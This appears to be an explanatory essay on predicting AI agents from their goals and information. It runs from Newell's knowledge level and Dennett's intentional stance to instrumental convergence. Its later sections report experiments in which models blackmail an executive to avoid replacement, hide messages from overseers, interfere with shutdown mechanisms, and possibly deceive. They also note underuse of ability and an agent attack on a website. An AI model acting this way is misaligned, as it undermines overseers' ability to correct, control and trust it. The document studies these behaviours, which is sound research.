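
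## Predicting AI agents from their goals and information

Engineers often predict what a computer program will do from its goal and the information it has, without reading its code. Unlike an investigator trying to explain the flustered driver, they could look inside if they wanted to. Allen Newell, a computer scientist who had worked with Herbert Simon since the 1950s, turned this habit into a theory. He presented it in 1980 in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The address appeared in print in 1981 and again in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982.

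### Newell's knowledge level

Computer scientists describe the same machine at several levels. An electrical engineer describes voltages, a logic designer describes bits, and a programmer describes symbols and what the program does with them. Each can work without knowing much about the levels below. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell proposed another level directly above the program. At this level the machine is an agent with a body, goals and knowledge, connected by a single law that Newell called the principle of rationality. If the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

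Suppose a hospital robot has to take blood samples from the third floor to the laboratory on the ground floor. There are two lifts, north and south, and the maintenance office has sent the robot a message that the north lift is out of order. A porter who knows about the errand and the message can predict that the robot will go to the south lift. She does not need to know how its program stores the building's layout or searches for a route.

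Newell defined knowledge by its function, as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. He took this idea from the way programmers talk. When they say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions, they mean that the program as it stands would never find the right move, however long it ran, not that some place in its memory is empty.

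The porter doesn't need a theory of robots to predict this one, because most of what it knows is about the building, which she knows too. She imagines having its goal, considers the same lifts and works out what she would do. Newell thought this was why people can predict one another so easily, although they know little about how brains work.

The principle often allows more than one action. If both lifts are working, the robot can take either to the laboratory, so the principle selects both. Newell therefore took "select" to mean that an action joins a set of candidates. He added principles to narrow the set, for example that an agent with two goals keeps only the actions that serve both. If the robot also has the goal of saving its battery, it will take the nearer lift.

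Newell denied that any list of such principles could settle every case. His example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a king makes his daughter's lover open one of two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman whom he must marry. The princess has found out which is which and signals to him, but the story ends without revealing which door she chose. She wants him to live but does not want to lose him to a rival, and nothing she knows reconciles these goals. An economist could give her a utility function that ranks the two outcomes. Newell objected that this gives up on deriving her choice from her goals and knowledge, because such a function only describes what she would choose.

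The principle can also attribute too much knowledge to an agent. At the knowledge level, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so a student who has just read the axioms of geometry already knows every theorem. Newell accepted this because he regarded the level as an approximation. It is good for predicting that people will find their way to their own bedrooms, but poor for predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. He called the level radically incomplete, meaning that whole ranges of behaviour can be explained only in terms of the agent's program.

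### How close Newell came to Popper

Newell's principle begins with an agent that "has knowledge", which corresponds to what Popper called information. Both left out how the agent holds it. Newell added that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) treat all knowledge as fallible, so his principle is a subjective version of situational logic, whereas Popper moved between the subjective and objective versions. But Popper did not credit agents with every consequence of their information.

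Newell's principle applies when the agent knows that an action "will lead to one of its goals". Popper required only that the action be appropriate, which covers more cases. To explain why someone stands for a national anthem, for example, Newell would have to give her the goal of respecting the custom. Neither principle requires the agent to find the best action.

Newell's principle ends with the clause that the agent "will select that action". Koertge's four steps lead to a single action, whereas Newell's principle may yield only a set of candidates. Newell's principle therefore needs no change to cover the customer with two equally good plumbers.

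Popper and Newell differ most over what to do when a prediction fails. If the robot goes to the north lift despite the message, Popper would keep the principle and look for an error in the description of the situation, perhaps that the message never arrived. Newell could look for the same error, but he could also open the program and find, for instance, that the robot stops searching for a route after two seconds and goes to whichever lift it used last. He expected such mixed explanations to be common. He noted that in everyday life people predict one another partly from goals and knowledge and partly from the kind of psychology Popper wanted to leave out, rough ideas about processing such as that people forget things and think less well under stress.

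Nothing in Newell's address supports some later accounts that present his principle as a development of Popper's. Newell does not mention Popper in the text or the references. He traces his view to Simon's work in the 1940s, and describes the extensions of the principle as a path already explored by game theory and decision theory. Popper also started from economics, and this common source is enough to explain the likeness. Yet Simon, Newell's main source, had argued against Latsis that economists could not ignore how people decide. Simon held both views because he thought that behaviour reflects the task when the task is easy for the agent, and reflects the agent's limits when it is hard.

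### The intentional stance

Newell thought that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett was trying to characterise the same class of systems. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, one uses its material and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will work as its designer intended, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent and works out what it should do, given its beliefs and desires. A person playing chess against a computer can expect it to take an undefended queen without needing to know much about its circuits.

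Dennett also explained what it is to have beliefs in terms of prediction. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes his definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". On this view, if the porter can predict a great deal of what the robot does by supposing that it believes the north lift is broken, nothing more is needed for the robot to really believe this.

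One objection to Popper is that his aims are mental states under another name. Dennett would agree, but would add that attributing an aim to someone requires no claim about a hidden process or feeling. If Dennett is right, Popper had less reason than he thought to avoid talking about beliefs and desires.

On Dennett's definition, whether something has beliefs depends on how well someone else can predict it, which can seem odd. Newell insisted that the knowledge level exists in the machine just as its circuits do, and noted that Dennett treated the levels as dependent on the observer. List expects many people to find the definition "too interpretivist", and asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent.

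The philosopher Ned Block went further in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in an hour's conversation and looks up each answer. It would converse like an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. No such machine could exist, because the list would be too long, but the example still makes it hard to accept that predictable behaviour is all there is to having a mind. It is a much weaker objection to using the stance for prediction, since the porter only needs to predict correctly what the lift will do.

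For prediction, it matters more whether the description still works when circumstances change. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, imagines a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. An agent that wanted a warm room and knew about the new wiring would keep the air conditioner off. The description "It wants the room at 20 degrees" therefore predicts the thermostat's behavior only while the wiring stays the same.

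Levine considers the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. When such an agent books the wrong flight, even the person who runs it asks what it was trying to do, and answering that requires evidence about the agent's goal.

### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to reach the coin, which fits both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of getting to the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. Moving the coin let them tell the two goals apart because the goals now led to different actions.

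Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no new situation can remove. They represent an agent by two parts. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each action in each state of the world, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule that states what the agent will do in every state. The planner includes everything rational or irrational about how the agent pursues its goals. An observer who watches for long enough can learn the whole policy,

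π = p(R),

but she sees neither p nor R separately.

Suppose p is fully rational and R rewards the hospital robot for delivering the samples. Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R).

Give this planner the opposite reward function, −R, which penalises delivery. The two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

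A rational robot that wants to deliver the samples acts exactly like an anti-rational robot that wants to fail and always does what serves its goal worst. They take the same lift in every building. Asking them what they want doesn't tell them apart, because answering is also an action, so the anti-rational robot would also say that it wants to deliver the samples.

Other pairs of planner and reward function also fit the robot's policy. The planner may ignore rewards and always produce this policy. Or it may consider only the reward for the next action, with a reward of 1 for each action the robot in fact takes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

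When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding two minus signs takes very little code, so the anti-rational robot is about as simple as the rational one. The problem is worse for humans, because the planner that ignores rewards is among the simplest explanations, needing only a description of what the person does. A reasonable account of someone's wants and weaknesses must also identify which of her actions were mistakes, so it tends to be longer. The argument is not fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable account is the shortest, but only by building the answer into the language.

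The observer therefore has to assume something about how goals lead to actions, because she cannot derive this from behaviour alone. This is a better reason for Popper to protect the rationality principle than most of those he offered. Without such an assumption, historians could not treat even a letter in which Charlemagne stated his aim as evidence of that aim, because a king who always worked against his own wishes could have written the same letter.

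The result does not favour complete rationality over other assumptions, though. Many programs that infer people's goals assume that people choose better options more often but not always, with the probability of each option proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Suppose a man has told his friends that he wants to give up chocolate, but he buys a bar on 80 of the next 100 days. The program would calculate that

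value of buying − value of not buying = ln(80/20) ≈ 1.4,

and conclude that he prefers to buy. If he goes on buying at the same rate, it will only become more certain. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such methods fail when people make the same mistake repeatedly. An investigator who trusts what he told his friends more than what he buys may be right, but she is making an assumption too.

Developers of AI agents have one advantage over historians because they know which behaviour they rewarded during training. But Levine warns that a trained agent often does not adopt that reward as its goal, as with the program that ran past the coin. Investigators can also read what an agent writes while it works. According to Levine, investigators of a July 2026 attack by AI agents on the website Hugging Face relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned about how to carry it out. Such transcripts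 help as Charlemagne's letter would, provided investigators assume that the text has its usual connection with what the agents do.

### Learning what an agent believes

An observer who knows what an agent wants and assumes that it is rational can learn a good deal about its *world model*, the account of causes and effects that its choices imply. Levine explains the method with an agent choosing between two treatments for a patient. A hidden condition determines which treatment works, and the observer can vary how common the condition is.

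Suppose treatment B cures half of all patients, with or without the condition. According to the agent's world model, treatment A cures 90 per cent of patients with the condition and an unknown share x of those without it. If a share α of patients have the condition, the agent should be indifferent between A and B when

0.9α + x(1 − α) = 0.5.

If the observer tells the agent different values of α and finds that it switches from B to A at α = 0.5, she can calculate that x = 0.1. If it switches at α = 1/3, x = 0.3. She has measured what the agent takes to be true without examining its program. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt used the same idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) to prove that an agent's choices almost always reveal its causal model of whatever affects its utility, if it chooses nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes to its environment.

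Levine adds that observers cannot recover both an agent's goal and its world model from behaviour alone without further assumptions. The man who paid 50 euros for flood insurance is a simple example, since he might have thought a flood likely or merely dreaded one. The method also requires the observer to be able to change the agent's world, but more often she has watched the agent in one setting and wants to predict what it will do in another.

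### A medical AI in a new situation

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can predict in this case. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility as calculated from its own world model, which may be wrong, and that the observer knows the agent's utility function. They also assume *grounding*, which means that the world model correctly predicts the effects of every available action in the training environment. Grounding is plausible for an agent that has tried all the actions there many times.

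In one example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which can be 0 or 1, and on a hidden factor that divides patients into five equally common types. In training, patients of types 1 and 4 have blood pressure 1, and the others have 0. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take another drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1.

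The table lists which treatments work for each type of patient in training, and which would work with the new drug according to two possible world models, A and B.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | What works in training | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | treatment 1 | treatment 1 | treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | treatment 1 | neither | treatment 0 |
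| 3 | 0 | treatment 0 | treatment 1 | treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | treatment 1 | treatment 0 |

In training, treatment 1 works for three of the five types and treatment 0 for two, so the system chooses treatment 1. Both models fit all the observations. With the new drug, treatment 1 has an expected value of 0.8 under model A, because it works for four of the five types, and treatment 0 has 0.2. Under model B, treatment 1 has an expected value of 0.4 and treatment 0 has 0.8. A system with model A would keep choosing treatment 1, while a system with model B would switch to treatment 0.

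The models agree on types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, but differ on the other three types because nobody has seen what happens to those patients when their blood pressure is 1.

Model A also describes how the patients really respond. A system with model B would have made no errors in training, but with the new drug it would choose the treatment that cures 20 per cent of patients over the one that cures 80 per cent. An observer who used the objective version of the rationality principle would wrongly expect it to choose treatment 1. To use the subjective version, she would have to know which model the system had, and she cannot learn that from its past behaviour.

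### When an observer can rule out an action

Sometimes past behaviour is enough. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can be sure that an agent will not take a certain action after a known change. The theorem is simplest when the agent has no other information about the patient in front of it. To find out whether the system might choose treatment 0 with the new drug, let

- a be the share of patients on treatment 1 in training who had blood pressure 1 and recovered,
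- b be the same share for treatment 0,
- m be the share of patients on treatment 0 whose blood pressure was not 1.

The observer can rule out treatment 0 if and only if

a > b + m.

The left side is the lowest value of treatment 1 under any world model compatible with the data, assuming treatment 1 helps none of the patients whose blood pressure the drug changes. The right side is the highest value of treatment 0 under any such model, assuming treatment 0 cures all of those patients. If the left side is greater, the system will not choose treatment 0. Otherwise, treatment 0 is at least as good as treatment 1 under some compatible world model.

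In the example, a is 0.4, b is 0.2 and m is 0.6, so the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6, which is 0.4 more. If the two treatments are exchanged, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.4 + 0.6, which is 0.8 more, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Suppose instead that 95 per cent of the patients in training had blood pressure 1, and that 80 per cent of those on treatment 1 had this blood pressure and recovered, but only 30 per cent of those on treatment 0 did. Then 0.80 is greater than 0.30 + 0.05, so the observer can be certain that the system will keep to treatment 1. The new situation has to resemble the old one closely enough that the unfamiliar cases cannot reverse the ranking of the treatments.

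The observer also needs to know what has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, no amount of earlier data rules out any action. Watching the system in several environments narrows the range of possible world models, and so does knowing something about how the causes work, for instance from medical research.

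The theorem also has versions with weaker assumptions. If the system's probabilities may differ slightly from the true ones, the shortfall grows from 0.4 to 0.55 in the researchers' illustration. If the system tolerates small losses of utility, an observer can rule out treatment 0 only when treatment 1 is better by more than that tolerance. If the system has developed its own measure of health, which agrees with recovery at least 90 per cent of the time when the patient has recovered, the shortfall is 0.64. Without any assumption about how the system's goal relates to recovery, the observer can't rule out anything. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here, because the theorem starts from a known goal and a rational agent.

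Some of a system's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to a patient if she would have done equally well had she belonged to another group, such as another sex. They prove that whether a system's world model implies that its decisions are fair in this sense can never be determined from its behaviour. The belief is about how the same patient would have fared in another group, which cannot be settled by observing actual patients.

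These results concern certainty, which investigators usually don't require. Model B may be a strange account of how blood pressure works, so a doctor might reasonably bet that the system has learned something closer to model A. But her bet would rely on a guess about what such systems tend to learn, which is not part of the situation as Popper described it.

### Different goals and the same means

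Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that some of an agent's behavior can be predicted without knowing its goals, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Suppose one system aims to cure malaria and another aims to make paperclips. Each will achieve less if somebody switches it off or changes its goal, and each can achieve more with more money and computing power. Omohundro and Bostrom concluded that capable agents with very different final goals will try to keep running, keep their goals and acquire resources. Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence*.

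The argument has the form of a situational explanation but includes almost nothing about the agent's aim. Similarly, the wheat farmers had to grow 10 tonnes whether they loved money or their parents' land.

Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to one room and the right door to a hall with three others, and the robot will stay for good in whichever room it picks. An observer doesn't know what the robot wants, so she treats each of the four rooms as equally likely to be its favourite. The favourite is behind the right door with a probability of 3/4, so a rational robot will probably go right. If engineers switch robots off in the left room, most of the goals the robot might have give it a reason to avoid that room. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

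The prediction holds even if we cannot tell whether an agent is rational or anti-rational. An anti-rational robot goes to the room it likes least, which is also behind the right door with probability 3/4.

But the figure of 3/4 assumes that the robot is equally likely to favour each of the four rooms, and developers do not choose an agent's goals at random. If they have trained the robot to go to the left room when asked, the number of rooms on the right is little help in predicting what it will do. The argument also holds only if the robot knows where the doors lead and plans beyond the next step.

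In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow examined the argument, granting its assumption that goals are random. He found that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires does lean towards keeping those desires, towards actions that leave less to chance, and towards actions that leave it more choices later, as in the example of the doors. He found no such tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources. He concluded that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that highly intelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

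Christian Tarsney's criticism in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) is more damaging to the argument as a way of predicting what agents will do, although he thinks the argument contains some truth. An observer often cannot tell which option gives an agent the most power without knowing its final goal. Suppose an agent can have either a well-equipped laboratory or a million followers on social media. The laboratory gives it more power if it wants to cure malaria, but the followers give it more if it wants to change an election. Tarsney thinks the prediction is more useful for an agent with a good chance of gaining almost complete control, since that would serve nearly any goal. Most agents will have no such option, so an observer still has to find out their goals to predict what they will do.

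## What experiments on language-model agents show

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. It becomes an agent when other software carries out the actions it writes, such as "move left" or "send this email", and reports back what happened. Such agents seem well suited to situational logic because their instructions usually state their aim, most of their information is text that the experimenter wrote, and the experimenter can change one sentence and run the same scene a thousand times. But an agent's training also affects what it does, and the aim in its instructions may not be the one that best predicts its behaviour.

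### Ability and effort

An agent that misses its goal may be unable to reach it or may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish these cases. They asked eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to build towers from three to five blocks in a text-based world. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible two-block tower. It could measure the blocks first, but each measurement had a random error of about a tenth of the block's height. They told the model about this error and that repeated measurements give a better estimate.

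If one block is 9 cm high and another is 8 cm, measuring each once gives the wrong order about one time in five. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to less than one time in a hundred. The model needs only a short command for each extra measurement, so an investigator who knows its aim and information would expect it to measure repeatedly.

The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate heights when it had nothing else to do. From this they calculated how high a tower it would build if it made full use of that ability. They then defined goal-directedness as

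GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose that two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. A model measures well enough to build one of 18 cm, but builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 cm over random picking when it could have gained 3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

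Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, a score of 1, on at least some tasks. All of them took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built with its poor estimates. GPT-4o could assemble a given set of towers almost perfectly, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved but stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

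Popper would look for something missing from the description of the situation. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model with that aim as well as the stated one has a reason to stop measuring early. This explanation needs independent evidence, for example that a model whose developers never rewarded brevity keeps measuring for longer.

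If a model doesn't use its full ability in the preliminary test either, the researchers will underestimate that ability and overestimate the model's goal-directedness. They accept this risk because they expect a short task to require less persistence than a long one. They ran the tests in March and April 2025 and excluded models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the environment's replies.

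### Acting on an inaccurate map

An agent may also fail because it has a mistaken picture of its surroundings. Historians have to infer a person's picture from letters and other actions, but researchers can look for a language model's picture in the numbers it computes as it works.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to move through a square grid to a goal, one step at a time, and the text it received showed the whole grid. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The researchers checked whether each move lay on a shortest path.

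On average, the goal and the layout predicted about 87 per cent of the moves. The share was 97 per cent on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. It was 100 per cent on open floors and 67 per cent in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the agent was not simply favouring certain directions. The goal and the layout therefore predict this agent very well when the problem is easy and much less well when it is hard, as Simon would have expected.

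The researchers then trained a small program, called a probe, to predict what was on each square from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It located the agent and the goal roughly, to within two squares on average, and the walls less well. Arghal and colleagues call the result the agent's cognitive map, and calculated which moves would have been best if the map had been accurate.

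This allows a direct comparison between the objective and subjective versions of the rationality principle. The objective version did slightly better, as about 87 per cent of the moves were best on the true grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded map. However, the decoded map showed only the single most likely square for the agent and for the goal, while the probe often spread its probability over several neighbouring squares. When the researchers considered three, five or ten likely positions, more of the moves fitted the decoded maps than the true grid.

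This second comparison is not quite fair, because each extra position gives a move another chance to count as right, and the true grid has only one position for the agent and one for the goal. A fairer test would allow the same leeway around the true positions.

Of the agent's moves that were wrong on the true grid, an average of 58 per cent were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Their figures support this better for some grids than for others. On grids with few walls, the share was 88 per cent, but two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so even an unrelated map would make many mistakes look sensible. In the densest mazes, where usually only one move is right, the share was 37 per cent.

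It is also uncertain whether the agent uses the map the probe finds. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with its activity on a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The agent's moves changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once. The probe shows that the model contains information about the grid, but not yet that this information produces the moves.

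Neither the true grid nor a mistaken map of it explains some of the agent's behaviour. When the agent needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. On another grid with two equally short paths, it picked up a useless key that lay on one of them in 67 per cent of runs, although its instructions favoured neither path. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from texts about games that keys mean progress. This looks more like a habit carried over from training than an additional aim, although an investigator could describe it as an aim.

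The agent also did badly when fog covered the squares it had not yet seen. It walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already found. Its input contained a full record of its earlier moves, but its written reasoning almost never mentioned them. A more powerful model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. An investigator who counted everything in the input as the agent's information would predict a much better route than the one it took.

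### Changing one fact at a time

Researchers who study AI safety want to know whether an agent's situation can lead it to act against the people it works for. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. The researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to have the model shut down and that he was having an affair.

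The researchers varied two facts: whether the firm's new plans conflicted with the goal it had given the model, and whether the firm was going to replace the model. When both were true, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79 per cent. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even without a conflict of goals. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made it less frequent but did not end it.

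These rates are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in an ordinary office, because the researchers had revised the scenario until it produced blackmail. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues complained in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that much research of this kind relies on anecdotes and lacks proper control conditions.

Revising a scenario also makes it harder to find the cause of the behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well in a scene where it faces replacement. Researchers rewrite the scene until the model misbehaves, then delete the threat of replacement and find that it misbehaves less. They have picked a wording that happened to produce misbehaviour in combination with the threat, so almost any change would probably have lowered the rate. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues call this circular analysis in *Propensity Inference* (2026).

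Most of these researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. They built 11 scenes in which a model could do something its overseers would not approve of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They varied up to 12 factors independently in each scene and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. They had to revise the scenes because the models hardly ever misbehaved at first, but they tested each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. The newest models were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, so the results do not cover the more capable systems released in 2026.

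Six of the factors were strategic, meaning that they affect whether the disapproved act would serve a goal. They were:

- whether the instructions gave the model a goal,
- whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted,
- whether someone was threatening to replace or restrict the model,
- whether anyone would review its actions,
- whether its reasoning was private,
- whether the act would achieve anything.

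The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and instructions about how to behave. The researchers measured each effect as a change in the odds. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 5 per cent to about 10 per cent, and a rate of 50 per cent to 67 per cent.

To compare the two groups of factors, they asked how much better one can predict the models' behaviour with each group than without it. Let S be the improvement from the strategic factors alone, N the improvement from the others alone, and T the improvement from all twelve. The share that belongs to the strategic factors is then

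½ × [S / T + (T − N) / T].

The first fraction is what the strategic factors explain alone, and the second is what they add once the others are known. If S is 60, N is 50 and T is 100, the share is 55 per cent. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30 and 70 per cent, and the average was slightly over half. More capable models did not have a consistently higher or lower share.

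The number depends on which twelve factors Järviniemi and colleagues chose and how vividly they wrote each one into the scenes, and they are unsure what to infer from it. The individual factors are easier to interpret. In 92 per cent of the cases where a stated goal or a conflict of goals had a large effect, it made disapproved acts more likely. Threats had less consistent effects. Both results are in the same direction as Anthropic's.

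Whether the act would achieve anything made little difference to what the models did, which is a problem for a situational explanation. An assistant that hides a message to influence a decision has no reason to hide it once the message can no longer affect that decision. If a model hides it anyway, that aim does not explain its action. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were responding more to striking features of the story than to the consequences of their actions. They add that the scenes often discussed a conflict of goals over several paragraphs but mentioned more subtly whether the act would work. The models may therefore have missed that information.

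Even a large effect can have more than one explanation. In one scene, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) almost always sent it when their goal did not conflict with the user's, but often failed to when it did. In the transcripts, the models often asked the user to clarify the request first. This could be sabotage, but a careful assistant might do the same on noticing a conflict, without wanting to block the email.

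### A survival aim or unclear orders

Experimenters can sometimes distinguish between two such accounts by changing the instructions. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism. While working through a series of maths problems, the models received a warning that asking for the next one would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3, in particular, often prevented the shutdown and carried on.

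One explanation is that the model aimed to survive. Another is that it had two instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and wasn't told which took priority. Either would lead it to resist the shutdown. But a model that aims to survive should still resist when it is told which instruction takes priority, and after it has finished the problems. It should also resist more when the shutdown is permanent.

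Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested these predictions in a similar environment, mainly on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| Instructions did not mention a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions said that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
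| Instructions said that the shutdown had priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown would also wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown came only after the model had finished the task | 100% |

The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so the low figure in the first row partly reflects runs in which it merely tried to hand in its answers early. In the last three versions, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in every one of 500 runs.

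Palisade's researchers found that clearer instructions did not always stop models from resisting shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, one version of the instructions put the shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Most models then resisted less, but the rate for xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93 per cent to 97. Palisade concluded that neither unclear instructions nor a drive to survive could be the whole explanation.

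When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its own environment, they also worked less well than DeepMind's instructions. Both sides therefore agree that small changes of wording matter a great deal. Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed the instruction less often in the system prompt, where developers put standing orders, than in the user's message. Moving an order to a more authoritative place should not make it less binding. The result resembles the effect of wording in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

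The results suggest that unclear orders explain the behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini better than a survival aim does, at least in this setting. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, so the results do not explain its behaviour. That behaviour is still not good evidence of a survival aim, because a model with a very strong aim of finishing the problems would do the same. Telling Grok 4 to shut down after the last problem would help to separate these two explanations.

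Readers of Google DeepMind's post disagreed about what it had refuted. One commenter argued that a model can work out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing, and still obey because it gives explicit orders more weight. On this view, the reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted is still present and may prevail in a situation that the orders don't anticipate. A reply defending the post distinguished a model that avoids a shutdown because it would interrupt the present task from one that has learned to preserve itself in general. The experiment is evidence only of the first. The aim of solving the problems and the warning about the next problem are enough for situational logic to explain why a model resisted. Whether the same model would resist in another situation depends on its aim there.

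*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical review, reaches a similarly limited conclusion. It accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but suggests that most of the results for the other models in Palisade's study count against widespread resistance. It finds no strong evidence of resistance where both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

### Role-play and suspected tests

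In all these experiments, the researchers assumed that a model treats the text of the scene as a description of its real situation, but it may instead treat the text as a story to continue. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda ran into this problem when they looked for clear examples of models deceiving someone (*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, 2025).

One test of honesty casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a security breach, the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but also described its own stiff posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. A guard who wants to hide the breach would reassure the President, and so would an author who wants to write a convincing guard. If the model is closer to the author, it is not trying to deceive anyone.

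Smith and colleagues looked for ways to tell the difference. When they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always dropped characters of this kind and identified itself as Gemini. But when its instructions said that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. The researchers conclude that a plausible instruction can change what a model takes to be true, so a false statement that follows from it may be an honest mistake.

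A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think that it needs to go out, or it may have learned only that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining as before, it is probably following a habit. Researchers can vary a model's situation in the same way, but each change of wording may also change whether the model treats the scene as fiction.

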